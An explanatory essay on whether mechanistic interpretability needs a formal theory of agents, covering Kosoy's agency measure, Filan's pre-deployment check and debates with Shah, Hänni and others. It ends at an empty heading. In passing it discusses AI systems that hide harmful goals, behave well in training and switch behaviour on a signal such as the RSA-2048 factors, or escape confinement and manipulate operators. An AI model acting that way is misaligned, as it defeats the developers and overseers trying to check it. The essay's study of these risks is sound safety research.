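# Does interpretability need a formal theory of agents to know what to look for?

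## What is the dispute, and why does Kosoy want a theory of agents?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the field has yet to solve. Its contributors come from AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, universities and small research groups. Much of the interest in the field comes from worries about safety. An AI system with a harmful goal might behave well whenever people test it, so a check that doesn't depend on behaviour would help. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025) complained that researchers could not catch models "red-handed" in deceitful thoughts. That left the argument over hidden power-seeking to theoretical reasoning, which some people find compelling and others laughable.

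Some alignment theorists (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) doubt that such a check can work yet. They think nobody can search a network for a goal until someone has defined precisely what a goal is and what kind of system has one. Vanessa Kosoy leads the most developed attempt to develop these definitions. Many researchers who study networks directly instead expect the right concepts to emerge as people analyze more networks.

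### What a researcher can see inside a network

Suppose a researcher has a language model and wants to know whether it pursues a goal that would harm people. She can read every number in it. The model is a neural network, which does simple arithmetic in layers of units (artificial "neurons"). Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a fixed number, adds up the results and passes on the sum. Training sets these multipliers, called *weights*, and they normally don't change afterwards. The numbers that flow through the network are called *activations*, and they change with every input.

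A unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 4 computes 2×3 − 1×4 = 2 and passes on 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −2, and in one common design the unit passes on 0. Large models contain billions of weights, but their basic parts are about this simple. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes the resulting hope that, because anyone with the computer can see the neurons, connections and activity, it ought to be possible to reverse-engineer the model, find the parts responsible for dishonesty, and redesign them.

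The numbers come without labels, and most of the field's tools are ways of labelling them. A *feature* is a pattern of activations, often across many units, that corresponds to something recognisable, such as "this text is in French". A *circuit* is a group of features or units, together with the weights that link them, that performs an identifiable task.

To test whether a piece of information is present, a researcher can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads activations. If *h* is the list of activations at some layer, a linear probe computes a score *w·h + b*, and the researcher fits *w* and *b* on labelled examples until the score is positive for, say, true statements and negative for false ones. A good probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, she can try *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern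 *v* to the activations while the network runs, so that *h* becomes *h + αv* (with *α* setting the strength), and seeing how the output changes. If adding the "French" pattern makes the model switch to French, the pattern plays some part in choosing the language.

To say that she had found a harmful goal, she would need more than a feature that becomes active when the text is about seizing power, since any model that can summarise *Macbeth* probably has one. A probe that separates harmful plans from harmless ones may only be detecting the topic. A better candidate would be a structure that ranks possible outcomes, shapes what the network does in many different situations, and redirects its behaviour when she alters it. But this description already contains a small theory of goals, which may be wrong, because a network could reliably steer events towards an outcome without any separate part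 that represents it.

People disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Trying to isolate objectives*, a forum post about finding the structure that corresponds to an objective in a network trained by reward, takes the view that some high-level targets need little conceptual clarification before researchers can start looking for them.

### Agents, policies and utility functions

Agent foundations research seeks a mathematical account of what agents are and how they can behave. In Will Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI* (2023), Kosoy informally defines an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world, and uses them to build long-term plans towards those goals. The definition covers humans and hypothetical aliens as well as machines. Kosoy aims to make it fully formal and study its consequences.

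In the formal version, a *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses actions given what it has observed, and a *utility function* scores outcomes by how much the agent values them. An ideal agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility, which is the average score weighted by how likely each outcome is. For example, a plan with a 30 per cent chance of an outcome scored 10, and otherwise an outcome scored 0, has an expected utility of 3, so the agent will choose it over a certain outcome scored 2. Kosoy told Petillo that she only understood the danger of AI once she saw it in these terms, because nothing in the mathematics requires a powerful optimiser's utility function to include anything that people care about.

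These objects describe a system from the outside. Two networks with different weights can follow the same policy, so a definition stated in terms of policies doesn't automatically give a researcher anything to look for in a network's activations.

Kosoy's own programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, builds on learning theory (the mathematics of what an algorithm can learn, and from how much data) and algorithmic information theory (which measures complexity by the length of computer programs). It starts from AIXI, a model of a perfect agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that could describe its world, treats shorter programs as more likely, updates on what it observes, and acts to maximise expected utility. No computer can run AIXI, and it doesn't fit real agents very well. For example, real agents have limited computing power and can care about things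 they never observe directly. Much of the agenda is an attempt to fix these mismatches. One problem on the agenda is how to tell which systems are agents, and of what kind, including agents that form by accident during training. This is close to our researcher's question, and Kosoy's proposed agency measure is a first attempt at an answer.

### Kosoy's case for theory

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, makes a case against relying on empirical research in general. It starts with proof. Given a mathematical theory of agents, researchers could prove that a certain AI design is aligned, or at least state a precise conjecture and gather strong support for it, as cryptographers do. This wouldn't bring certainty. It would move the doubt into the assumptions, where people can examine it, whereas an informal safety argument is a string of plausible steps, any of which may hide an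 assumption that nobody wrote down. Kosoy compares a provably secure protocol, which is no help to a user whose password is a birthday. Somebody still has to check that the real system meets the assumptions. (With a trained network, that might well mean looking inside it, so even a finished theory would leave work for interpretability.)

The argument most relevant to empirical work is about extrapolation. Measurements on existing systems may show a trend, but without a theory nobody knows how far the trend holds. Kosoy told Petillo that behaviour might go through a phase transition, an abrupt change that can't be seen coming in earlier data, or that developers might simply switch to different algorithms. She compared climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. Without that physics, people could argue forever about whether something else caused the warming,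 and she thinks AI is roughly in that position. Waiting for clearer evidence is a poor option, because an AI escaping its confinement or manipulating its operators would be a very late warning, and trial and error is unusable once a single error can kill everyone.

In interpretability, the worry would be that a probe that detects deceptive answers in one model stops working in a larger one without anyone noticing. That worry seems fair, but a theory only solves this problem if it covers the systems in question, and Kosoy said in the same interview that nobody has a good mathematical theory of why deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) works. So for now, the theorists have no firmer basis for extrapolation than anyone else, though they do have a plan for getting one.

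Kosoy also values theory for its vocabulary. An engineer who knows the concepts of heat, work, temperature and entropy reasons better about engines, even without calculating anything, and a theory of agents might do the same for people who design AI. But working steam engines came more than a century before Sadi Carnot's theory of 1824, and Carnot arrived at the theory by thinking about them. A researcher who expects the right concepts to come from studying networks could cite the same example.

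Kosoy's broadest claim in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is that, for any part of agency researchers have not explained, an AI without it is probably too weak to protect humanity and an AI with it is probably misaligned. Kosoy reasons that alignment is a small target, so a large effect that nobody accounted for is likely to make the AI miss it.

The claim about weakness depends on Kosoy's view that the purpose of aligned AI is to defend people against dangerous AI that others build. Anyone who hopes to rely on weaker systems, and on laws against stronger ones, can reject that premise. The claim about the small target depends on the view that human values are a narrow product of evolutionary accidents. It also depends on an observation Kosoy takes from the alignment researcher Nate Soares, that enough optimisation of almost any kind will eventually produce capable agents, as evolution did,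 but nothing comparable steers them towards human values. Petillo asked whether training on human writing helps. Kosoy thought it did, somewhat, but saw no guarantee that a system would stay aligned when it had to act far outside its training data.

Even if all of that is true, the missing explanations might start from experiments on neural networks rather than from mathematics. This is where Kosoy and the empirical researchers disagree.

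### How the theory would bear on deep learning

Petillo asked whether the theory could ever help judge systems such as language models, and Kosoy described three ways it might. In the most direct, someone would develop a theory of deep learning, or a set of strong conjectures about it, which researchers could combine with the theory of agents. Together, the two might support proofs, or at least solid arguments, about particular trained systems.

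*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* allows that transformers, the type of network behind language models, may already learn in roughly the way the programme is trying to describe. But it gives the topic low priority, because academics already work on it and a breakthrough might speed up AI capabilities. Kosoy is a little more hopeful in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request for the research group CORAL. The group studies how learning algorithms can exploit the fact that the world is made up of parts, and Kosoy thinks this may explain why deep learning generalises. At the time, CORAL consisted of Kosoy and one colleague, Alex Appel.

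The theory might instead lead to new algorithms, outside deep learning, that people understand from the start. Interpreting today's networks would then matter mainly for finding out how dangerous they are in the meantime.

Failing that, researchers could reason by analogy. An older method called Q-learning keeps a table of how much long-run reward to expect from each action in each situation, and a mathematical theory describes when the table's entries become accurate. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network. The theory's guarantees no longer hold, but the design often still works. Kosoy imagines something similar for alignment, where researchers would reason rigorously about a toy agent and build a practical system along the same lines. The analogy would at least give our researcher hypotheses about what the parts of the practical system should be doing, which she could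 check against the activations.

A theory of deep learning is easy to confuse with a theory of agents, but someone could want one without the other. *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* argues that interpretability will need a much more general mathematical framework for deep learning before people can rely on it for safety. The post also raises the concern that careful mathematics moves too slowly to keep up with the engineering.

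Slowness is also a problem for Kosoy's plan. In December 2023 Kosoy told Petillo that "multiple decades" probably remained before AI could threaten human existence, and described language models as attempts to imitate people. Petillo guessed that developers would eventually add reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, and Kosoy agreed that this or something else would come. Developers have since added it on a large scale, so Kosoy's description fits the language models of 2023 better than today's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had supported Kosoy's work, had by then turned towards policy because its researchers thought too little time was left for theory. Kosoy replied that policy can only delay the danger, and that theory is the best use of the extra time. That reply still makes sense if the estimate of decades was too long, but the theory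 is then much less likely to be finished in time.

### What Kosoy says about interpretability

In the interview, Kosoy said she wanted theorists and experimenters to work together. Experimenters would find new phenomena to explain, and theorists would suggest which experiments to run. She thought theory had fallen behind and should get extra effort.

Kosoy's *AI Alignment Metastrategy* (2023), which followed a few weeks later, is stricter about the order of work, putting theory first and then low-risk experiments to test it. It also addresses interpretability directly when it criticizes the plan that leading AI companies present, which is to advance capabilities a step, align the new system, check the result with tests and interpretability tools, and repeat. Kosoy objected that the check would need tools able to detect any unintended motivation in the system's reasoning before the first round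 was over. She thought such tools were a long way off and wasn't sure that they could exist for every kind of AI design. She also asked how anyone would know that such a tool worked "without either a theoretical foundation or an alternative reliable method of measurement".

In the second half of that question, Kosoy is asking how to validate a tool. An independent check would be enough for that, even without a theory of agents. For instance, experimenters could test the tool on networks in which they have planted a known goal. Daniel Filan demands more in *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020), where he treats a theory of agents as an important part of knowing what to look for. Kosoy does hope to use interpretability eventually, on scaled-down models of an AI built from a theory of agents, but with tools that also come from that theory.

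## Why might researchers not know what to look for?

Filan's view that a theory of agents tells people what to look for is one piece of a longer argument, which several alignment theorists have made in parts. Put together, it goes like this:

1. The questions that matter most for safety are about a system's goals and beliefs, and about whether it is deceiving people.
2. Nobody can read these things directly from the weights.
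3. To recognise them, a researcher has to know what form they take inside a network.
4. Looking at networks will not, by itself, teach her that form.

If all four premises are true, researchers need another way to work out the form, and agent foundations is the obvious candidate. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth, who works in that field, describes people who expect little progress on alignment until someone answers questions such as what it means for part of the world to optimise something, or how an agent can model a world bigger than itself.

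The first premise holds for only some safety questions. A developer might also ask whether a system is *able* to do something catastrophic, and laws or confinement could reduce the danger without anyone knowing the system's goals. The second premise is true but doesn't prove much. The weights have no label for French either, and researchers can find a feature for French because they can recognise French. So most of the argument depends on whether goals are harder to recognise than French, and whether studying networks would make goals easier to recognise.

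### A check before deployment

In a 2020 post, Filan supposes that powerful AI will consist of something like today's neural networks, and that training won't show how it behaves after release. Developers can't simulate everything the chief executive of Amazon might have to deal with, for instance, and people will change their behaviour in response to the system, sometimes to exploit it.

A system could also wait for a sign that training is over. Filan's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Nobody knew its two prime factors in 2020, so training data couldn't include them. A system that came across the factors years later could confirm them with one multiplication, conclude that it was no longer in training, and start to behave differently.

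Filan therefore wants developers to find out before release whether a system is able to cause human extinction and whether it might try. This limits which definitions of "agent" they can use. A *structural* definition refers to facts about a system that are easy to learn before it runs. A *performance-based* definition refers to facts that people can learn only once it is running, and a *subjective* definition refers to what an observer believes about the system or wants from it.

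Filan accepts only structural definitions. With a performance-based definition, developers may not be able to identify an agent until it is already doing harm, and with a subjective one, they have nothing they can easily measure. One proposal defines an agent as a system whose behaviour people can't usefully predict from its mechanism, but can predict by assuming that it comes close to optimising some objective. Filan rejects this definition as both subjective and performance-based, because usefulness depends on who is predicting, and nobody can check the prediction until the system has acted.

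An easy way to make a subjective definition structural is to define the property by what an observer reports. For example, one could call a system frightening if the nearest human, when asked, says that it frightens them. Anyone can check whether a system meets this definition, but it doesn't help that human decide whether to be frightened.

Filan thinks a better conversion is possible when a definition depends only on an observer's beliefs. Physicists define temperature as *T = ∂E/∂S*, the rate at which a system's energy *E* rises with its entropy *S* while its volume and number of particles stay fixed. Entropy depends on how much an observer knows about the particles, so Filan counts this definition as subjective. But people can also put a thermometer in contact with the system, wait, and read off the number, and for a rational observer the two definitions agree in almost every case. In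 effect, he is asking for a thermometer for agency. (As with the steam engine, the thermometer came long before the theory.)

It isn't obvious how strictly Filan can forbid running the system. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that many interpretability tools compute a network's outputs on chosen inputs, and asked why that doesn't count as running it. Filan answered that it does count if the outputs can reach anything that could cause a catastrophe, though running the system in a sandbox might still be acceptable if its behaviour there revealed enough about its behaviour outside.

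That seems reasonable, but it relaxes the rule considerably. Activations exist only while a network runs, so a definition limited to facts available before the network runs would let our researcher use only the weights. If she may run the network in a sandbox, the definition can mention activations too. It still can't rely on good behaviour in the sandbox alone, because a system that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 would behave well there.

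Filan acknowledges that this could fail because the information developers need might take impossibly long to extract from a network, and because nobody has satisfactorily defined "optimisation" or "belief" in terms of computation. He also holds only a weaker form of the fourth premise. He wants theorists to say what information the tools should extract, and interpretability researchers to show theorists what information the tools can extract. He finds it plausible that a theory of how to make systems transparent should start with people "messing around" with the systems they have.

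### Which agents, and at what cost?

Shah thought people should do more work on analysing networks, but he doubted Filan's account of how that work would prevent a catastrophe. One of his objections was that understanding the agents that arise in training requires a theory of arbitrary agents, not ideal ones. A trained network might have goals that conflict, or that it pursues only in some situations, and a researcher looking for a single utility function could miss them.

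Filan replied that a theory of very good agents would be enough, because developers could discard any system that wasn't one. A company seems unlikely to discard a profitable model, though. Developers would also need a way to tell which systems to discard, which is the problem they wanted the theory to solve.

In a related objection, another reader argued that ideal theories of intelligence require far too much computation, so real systems depend on shortcuts, and these may be most of what there is to understand. Filan answered that shortcuts can have their own mathematics, as they often do in the study of algorithms, and that people need to understand only the machines they build. Kosoy's agenda is partly an attempt to supply that mathematics, but the objection stands until it succeeds.

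Shah's second objection was that understanding a network cost far more than training it. By 2020, Chris Olah and his colleagues had spent several years trying to understand a single image classifier. Shah put the effort at roughly ten person-years, or $2.5 million at $250,000 a year. Training such a network cost about $50, so understanding it cost 50,000 times as much. Shah thought this ratio should be reduced by at most a factor of two for researchers' time, at most another factor of two for tuning the training process, and perhaps a factor of ten for collecting data. With all three reductions, the ratio is still 1,250.

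Both of them expected later efforts to take less work, because the early ones had taught people what to look for. Filan was also trying to train networks that divide into modules, which people could understand one at a time. Shah suspected that the work would grow faster than the networks did, because even a modular network may not have modules that people can easily pick out, and an AI that is better than humans at something may use concepts that humans lack. He found it more plausible that laws, safety benchmarks or more cautious developers would prevent a catastrophe.

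These are 2020 estimates for human labour. AI systems can now do a lot of this work, although Filan didn't want a machine-learning system to do it unless people had already made that system transparent. The estimates are also for understanding the whole network. If our researcher knew what a goal looked like, she could ignore most of the network. So the labour required counts against Filan's plan as it stands, but is also a reason to want the kind of definition he is asking for.

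### Logic in a mathematician's brain

In a later short post, Filan wrote that mechanistic interpretability is supposed to show which algorithm a model implements, but someone still has to know which algorithms are good. This problem differs slightly from recognising a goal. A researcher could have a complete and correct description of an algorithm and still not know whether it was safe to release, and studying it further will not give her a standard to judge it by. One reader compared this part of agent foundations to normative ethics, the study of how people ought to act.

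Kaarel Hänni, who also works on alignment, replied with a stronger argument. In Hänni's example, nobody has invented first-order logic, the formal language in which mathematicians can write a statement such as "every number has a successor" and check a proof line by line. A scientist records everything that happens in a mathematician's brain during a proof. Hänni thinks the scientist would have great trouble discovering the logic from the recordings, because at the level of neurons it would appear only in a heavily "encrypted" form.

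Hänni thinks people who study neural networks are in a similar position. They don't know what sort of structure thinking has. It could be a library of small programs that the system combines and rewrites, a probabilistic model of the world that supports planning, or reasoning in an internal logical language. They also don't know how the parts of a mind correspond to things outside it, or what values are. Hänni guesses that translating a network into a smaller circuit of simple logical operations would get researchers at most a tenth of the way to the understanding they need to align it.

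Hänni distinguishes three versions of this claim. The mildest is that better ideas about the structure of minds would help researchers who look at models. Hänni's own claim is that looking at models is hopeless unless researchers already have some of the right ideas. The most extreme is that researchers don't need to look at models at all, because they are more likely to find the right ideas by examining their own thinking, and would then have nothing left to look for.

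The mildest claim is surely right. One example comes from computational mechanics, a mathematical theory that describes, among other things, how an observer's beliefs about a process change as new data arrive. Researchers used it to predict that a small transformer's activations would form a particular fractal shape, and then found the shape. Few people would have thought to look for it otherwise. But computational mechanics is a theory of prediction, and the researchers didn't need to know what an agent is to use it.

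The most extreme claim doesn't help much with the problem at hand. With a perfect theory of agents, we might know what goals are, but we would still have to examine a particular network to find out which goal it had picked up in training. The claim makes more sense as advice to people who want to build a new kind of AI from a theory, as Kosoy does.

Hänni's own claim is harder to judge, and the example of logic supports it only partly. Gottlob Frege published the first modern system of logic in 1879 without studying brains, but he had centuries of written proofs to work from. The equivalent for a language model would be to study its outputs, which are easy to collect. First-order logic also works better as a standard for finished proofs than as a description of how mathematicians think, since much of their thinking is informal. A neuroscientist who knew the logic might search a mathematician's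 brain for it, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that the mathematician wasn't reasoning. A theory of ideal agents could mislead interpretability researchers in the same way, which was Shah's worry.

### The alien computer

Hänni recommended *Koan*, a 2024 dialogue by the forum writer TsviBT that covers the fourth premise in more detail. In it, an explorer finds a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation. The explorer can watch the memory change but doesn't know what the program does. In one version, the program uses a hash table, which the explorer has never heard of.

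A hash table stores each item at an address calculated from the item. If the rule is "take the last digit", the program puts 27 in slot 7 and can later find it by going straight to slot 7 instead of searching the whole list. If the next item is 47, slot 7 is already full, so the program needs another rule, such as "use the next free slot".

This looks like a mess to someone watching the memory. The table is stored in a different region each time, and some programming languages change the address rule at random between runs, so the same data can produce a different pattern. TsviBT allows that an expert on hash tables could sometimes work out what was going on, but someone without the concept could collect correlations for years and not arrive at it. TsviBT contrasts this with Michael Faraday, whose experiments with magnets and currents put him much closer to the laws he was looking for.

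The dialogue's advice is to program a computer to do something useful, such as helping to run a large business. Anyone who does this for long enough will need to look things up quickly, may well invent the hash table, and can then return to the alien machine knowing what to look for. By analogy, people who want to understand minds should observe their own thinking, deliberately change it, and see what happens. But one of the speakers notices that a programmer could let an automated search find a program that does the job, and never learn about the hash table inside it. That is more or less how people came to have language models they don't understand.

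The puzzle is harder than real interpretability in at least one way, because the explorer isn't allowed to use the computer normally, a restriction TsviBT concedes is artificial. Our researcher can give a network any input she likes, change any activation and run it again. TsviBT also admits that the proposed alternative, phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience from the inside), had little success in the last century. Even a good account of human thought would help with neural networks only if they work on the same principles, and researchers would have to look inside the networks to check that.

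Dmitry Vaintrob, who is more hopeful about interpretability, agrees with about half of the dialogue. In *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, he replies that people have already made sense of physics, which is just as alien, mostly by patching up bad theories. After Max Planck introduced energy levels in 1900, physicists spent 25 years assembling rules about which orbits an electron could occupy. The rules roughly fitted the measurements, though everyone admitted they made no sense. Then Werner Heisenberg treated a table of numbers from this theory as a matrix and found a single explanation for many of the separate results. Vaintrob thinks the starting concepts matter little as long as people keep testing them.

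This seems like strong evidence against the fourth premise, if "looking" includes forming rough ideas and testing them, which is what interpretability researchers do. Vaintrob's history is less reassuring about goals. Physicists knew a theory was wrong when it gave the wrong numbers. Vaintrob argued in the discussion that interpretability has even more data and easier tests than physics. That is true of claims about what a network will do when somebody changes an activation, but it is less clear what measurement would show that a researcher had labelled the wrong structure as the network's goal.

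Researchers may be able to find a structure without knowing its form. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates how. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, and a glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across it. Suppose somebody can see only two cells and notices that activity in one tends to follow activity in the other. Gliders passing over both cells would explain this. ARC hopes to find hidden structures in a model by searching for the reasons behind such correlations, and the same method might work in messier AI systems. The third premise would then be too strong, because a researcher could find the glider without a description of it. She would still need some idea of what goals do in order to decide which correlations a goal should explain, but perhaps not of what goals look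 like inside a network.

### Does the theory get any feedback?

In a December 2024 post-mortem on the field of alignment, Wentworth accused most researchers of working on easy problems instead of the ones that matter. A commenter, sunwillrise, replied that the theorists were at least as guilty, because people are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning when nothing corrects them along the way. Agent foundations has few experiments that could show whether its mathematics is likely to be useful, and for every simplified model that captures what matters about a complicated system, many others look similar but don't. Sunwillrise thought that physicists do well on hard problems largely because they can test their answers, and gave string theory as an example of what happens when they can't.

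Sunwillrise also complained that Kosoy's work, along with Wentworth's and several other programmes, doesn't account for the fact that today's AIs are language models trained further with reinforcement learning. Even a correct theory might describe concepts that a given AI doesn't use. Wentworth hopes that many different minds will settle on the same "natural" concepts, but by 1600 human brains had been much the same for perhaps 200,000 years, and nobody yet had a formal concept of temperature or entropy. Sunwillrise admitted to overstating some of this. Another commenter objected that mathematicians who model a real situation usually end up with a handful of serious candidates, not millions.

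The lack of feedback probably explains part of the difference in popularity between the two approaches. A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* thought that interpretability attracts people because it offers well-defined projects and quick results, which most other alignment work doesn't. The commenter granted that one could reasonably want more people to work on problems without those attractions. Quick results show that a project is making progress, though possibly on the wrong problem.

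Someone who works on detecting objectives in AI systems gave sunwillrise roughly that answer. Suppose our researcher finds activations that correspond to knowing how to deceive people. Like the feature for seizing power, they might only help the model understand others, such as a dishonest customer. To rule that out, she has to know what it would mean for the model itself to be deceptive. She still has to know this if she works with language models, although it may be easier because she only has to work out what deception looks like in one kind of system. The person who answered sunwillrise agreed that reliable feedback matters, but preferred picking one property, such as honesty, to Wentworth's approach of looking for the building blocks of every concept.

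This is a good reply to anyone who thinks researchers can do without concepts, but a weaker defence of Kosoy's kind of theory. Our researcher could, for example, define deception for one experiment as giving an answer that the model's activations show it has rejected. She could then compare cases where the model does this with cases where it reads about somebody else doing it. If the same activations appeared in both, she would know that she hadn't yet found what she was looking for. Her definition could easily be wrong, but she would have a way to discover the mistake.

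## Can agency and values be defined in a form that could be found in a network?

A definition of deception that works for one experiment is much narrower than a definition of goals that works for any system. The obvious general definition, that a system has a goal if its policy maximises some utility function, applies to everything. For any policy, there is a utility function that gives 1 to histories in which the system follows the policy exactly and 0 to all others. By this definition, even a rock has the goal of lying still. As *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out, the policy is optimal for such a utility function whatever the system believes about the world.

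The same problem arises in more realistic cases. If somebody loses most of his chess games, his moves fit both the explanation that he wants to win but plays badly and the explanation that he wants to lose and is good at it. By Kosoy's account, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann concluded from this kind of reasoning that nobody can assign a utility function to a system from its behaviour alone. If they are right, that is a reason to look inside the system, where there might be more evidence. Kosoy thinks they are wrong, because some explanations that fit the behaviour are much more contrived than others, and a definition can penalise the contrived ones.

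### Kosoy's agency measure

Kosoy's proposal, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), relies on *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity *K(x)* of an object *x* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because a program that prints it has to contain nearly the whole record. Switching to another programming language changes *K* by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

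To score a policy *π*, start with a candidate utility function *U* and some candidate beliefs. The beliefs come from a choice of programming language *M*, since an agent of AIXI's type treats a world as more likely if it has a shorter description in *M*. Then:

1. Work out how much utility *π* can expect, given those beliefs.
2. Among all policies that can expect at least as much, find the one with the shortest program, and call it *π′*.
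3. Take the length of that program and subtract the number of bits needed to specify *U* and *M*.
4. Do this for every possible *U* and *M*, and keep the highest result.

In symbols, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines the score as

*g(π) = sup over U, M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]*,

where the minimum covers every *π′* that does at least as well as *π*, and "sup" means the highest value, or the limit that the values approach. The first term is large when no simple policy does as well. The second term is large when the goal or the beliefs are contrived.

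In an invented example that ignores the bits needed for beliefs, a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. One candidate goal merely rewards following that policy, so it has to contain the policy and also takes about 1,000 bits. Even if no shorter policy does as well on this goal, the result is 1,000 − 1,000, or about zero. Another candidate goal takes 200 bits, and no policy shorter than 1,000 bits does as well on it. The result is 1,000 − 200 = 800, so the second goal is a much better account of what the policy is for.

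Kosoy suggests reading the score as roughly the number of a policy's bits that contribute to its agency. The score can't be much higher than the policy's length, because every policy does at least as well as itself. A rock's policy is very short, so it scores close to zero. AIXI scores infinity because no program can match it.

The measure also gives a sensible result for the chess player. A tiny program that always resigns would lose at least as often as he does, so the goal of losing scores close to zero. The goal of winning explains his play better, as long as a program has to be more complicated than that to win as often as he does.

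### What is still open

ADAM is uncomputable because no program can calculate *K* for every object and step 4 covers every computable utility function. Kosoy says the measure inherits AIXI's other problems, and expects to replace *K* with something more practical.

Another problem is that *K* measures a program's length but not its running time. A reader of Kosoy's post argued, without claiming a full proof, that some very capable agents would get low scores because programs that optimise by brute force are short. For example, a chess program that follows every line of play to the end of the game might take a page of code, and it would play perfectly given enough time. No grandmaster plays better than that, so the goal of winning at chess can't give a grandmaster a score higher than the length of that program, however skilled the grandmaster is.

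Kosoy agreed that this was important and called the current version a toy model. A realistic version would also penalize a policy for computation. In an earlier sketch, Kosoy penalized the time and memory a policy uses when it runs, and the computation used to produce it beforehand, which for a neural network would be training. The penalties are logarithmic, so searching through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about the same penalty as *n* extra bits of program.

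It isn't clear that anyone could recover a single goal even from a perfect agent. Some ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the agent's choices, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day is warmest. Kosoy conjectured that this is essentially the only ambiguity once the beliefs are fixed. More precisely, if an ideal agent's policy is optimal for two computable utility functions, the two should match after rescaling, at least among futures that begin the same way for long enough. A later note in the post marks the conjecture as false in that form, though other versions might be true.

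This may not matter much to someone who only wants to predict a system, since two utility functions that lead to the same policy in every situation predict the same behaviour. It matters more for Kosoy's own plan, in which an AI infers a user's goals from the user's policy and then pursues them more capably than the user could. Two utility functions might lead to the same policy for a person but different policies for a more powerful system.

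Under Kosoy's standard for success, Criterion A, an AI is approximately aligned when it approximately maximises the expected value of the user's utility function, where the expectation uses the *user's* beliefs. In Kosoy's account, the AI can still come to know more than the user, because it starts from the user's beliefs and then updates on more evidence. An AI with the right goals but very different starting beliefs could do something terrible, for instance because it became convinced that it was living in a simulation.

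To check Criterion A, our researcher would need the utility functions and beliefs of both the network and the user, so she would have to measure a person as well as a network. She would also need the right kind of utility function. The ones in ADAM, like AIXI's, cover only what the system does and observes, and an AI that wants fewer people to have malaria is very different from one that wants to see fewer reports of malaria. Kosoy has proposed some fixes.

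### From a policy to a part of a network

Even if all of these problems were solved, ADAM would still score policies, and very different networks can share a policy. Developers could therefore use it to learn that a network was an agent, and perhaps what its goals were, but not where in the network to look.

A policy covers every possible input, including Filan's example of the factors of RSA-2048, so ADAM would in principle take account of a system waiting for a signal. But developers can't easily learn the whole policy before they run the system, so ADAM doesn't provide the structural definition Filan asked for.

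Kosoy's proposed *agent detector* comes closest to connecting a formal definition of agency to something that could be found in a network. It addresses a problem for an AI that is supposed to learn from a human's policy, which is that the AI has to know where the human stops. The human's actions might be muscle contractions, signals leaving the brain, or signals leaving the cortex, and it is unclear whether an inner monologue counts as an action at all. Kosoy wants to combine ADAM with infra-Bayesian physicalism, a framework for specifying which computations a universe is running. Given a hypothesis about the universe, the detector would use ADAM to pick out which of those computations are agents and return a list of them.

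A trained network is like a small universe in which people can record every computation, so one could imagine applying the detector to it. A researcher would choose a group of units, treat the activations coming in as observations and the ones going out as actions, and measure how agent-like the group is. But there are about 10³⁰ ways to choose a group from just 100 units, and each choice would need a score that nobody can compute. The researcher would also have to decide how high a score a group needs to count as an agent, since a network may contain many parts that are good at some narrow job. Kosoy has described the detector only informally and admits not knowing how it would work in practice, even for humans.

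### Would there be a goal to find?

Goals would be much easier to find in a network if they took a simple form. Wentworth once proposed an approach that depends on this, in which researchers would find the part of a network that searches for plans, find the goal that feeds into it, and replace that goal with a better one. Shah thought the approach was worth considering, but he doubted that the systems we care about would contain a search process and goal of this kind.

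Shah's main reason was that search is inefficient. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is coming up with those plans. Changing the goal used to choose among them might not help much.

Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to mean trying everything. Route-finding programs use rules of thumb to decide what to explore first, and they can generate the rules by ignoring some of the constraints. In a maze, for example, a program can pretend that the walls aren't there and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a guide. This works for any exit, so a new destination doesn't need a new method. Another commenter thought that even a little selection was valuable if a system could judge plans better than chance. (If the quality of plans follows a bell curve, the best of 100 random plans is,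 on average, about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one.)

Shah pointed out that if a whole network were one search for one goal, training would probably fill it with shortcuts specific to that goal, and these would remain after somebody swapped the goal. If the network instead used search as a tool for one subgoal after another, the part to worry about would be whatever chose the subgoals. Wentworth had the second design in mind, and wanted to change only the outermost task, from which the subgoals follow. He thought people already work a bit like this, and gave the example of a colleague who, in one job, had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas and moderated online debates. Shah accepted that a network could have this design and saw no very strong reason why the plan would fail on it, but he still expected real systems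 to be more closely tuned to their training than that.

The argument resumed in late 2024, after OpenAI released models that do better when they reason for longer before answering. One commenter found it ironic that Shah had called search inefficient. Shah replied that thinking for longer is very different from having an explicitly represented goal that somebody could replace, and that he seriously doubted the first transformative AIs would have one. His opponent pointed out that people can redirect these models just by changing the prompt, or the program that judges candidate answers. Shah agreed, but said that if this were still true of superintelligent systems, alignment would have turned out not to be a problem. That seems right, since nobody needs interpretability to find a goal that is written in the prompt. The worrying case is a goal that the prompt doesn't control, and the new models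 are weak evidence about what such a goal would look like.

### What a capable agent must contain

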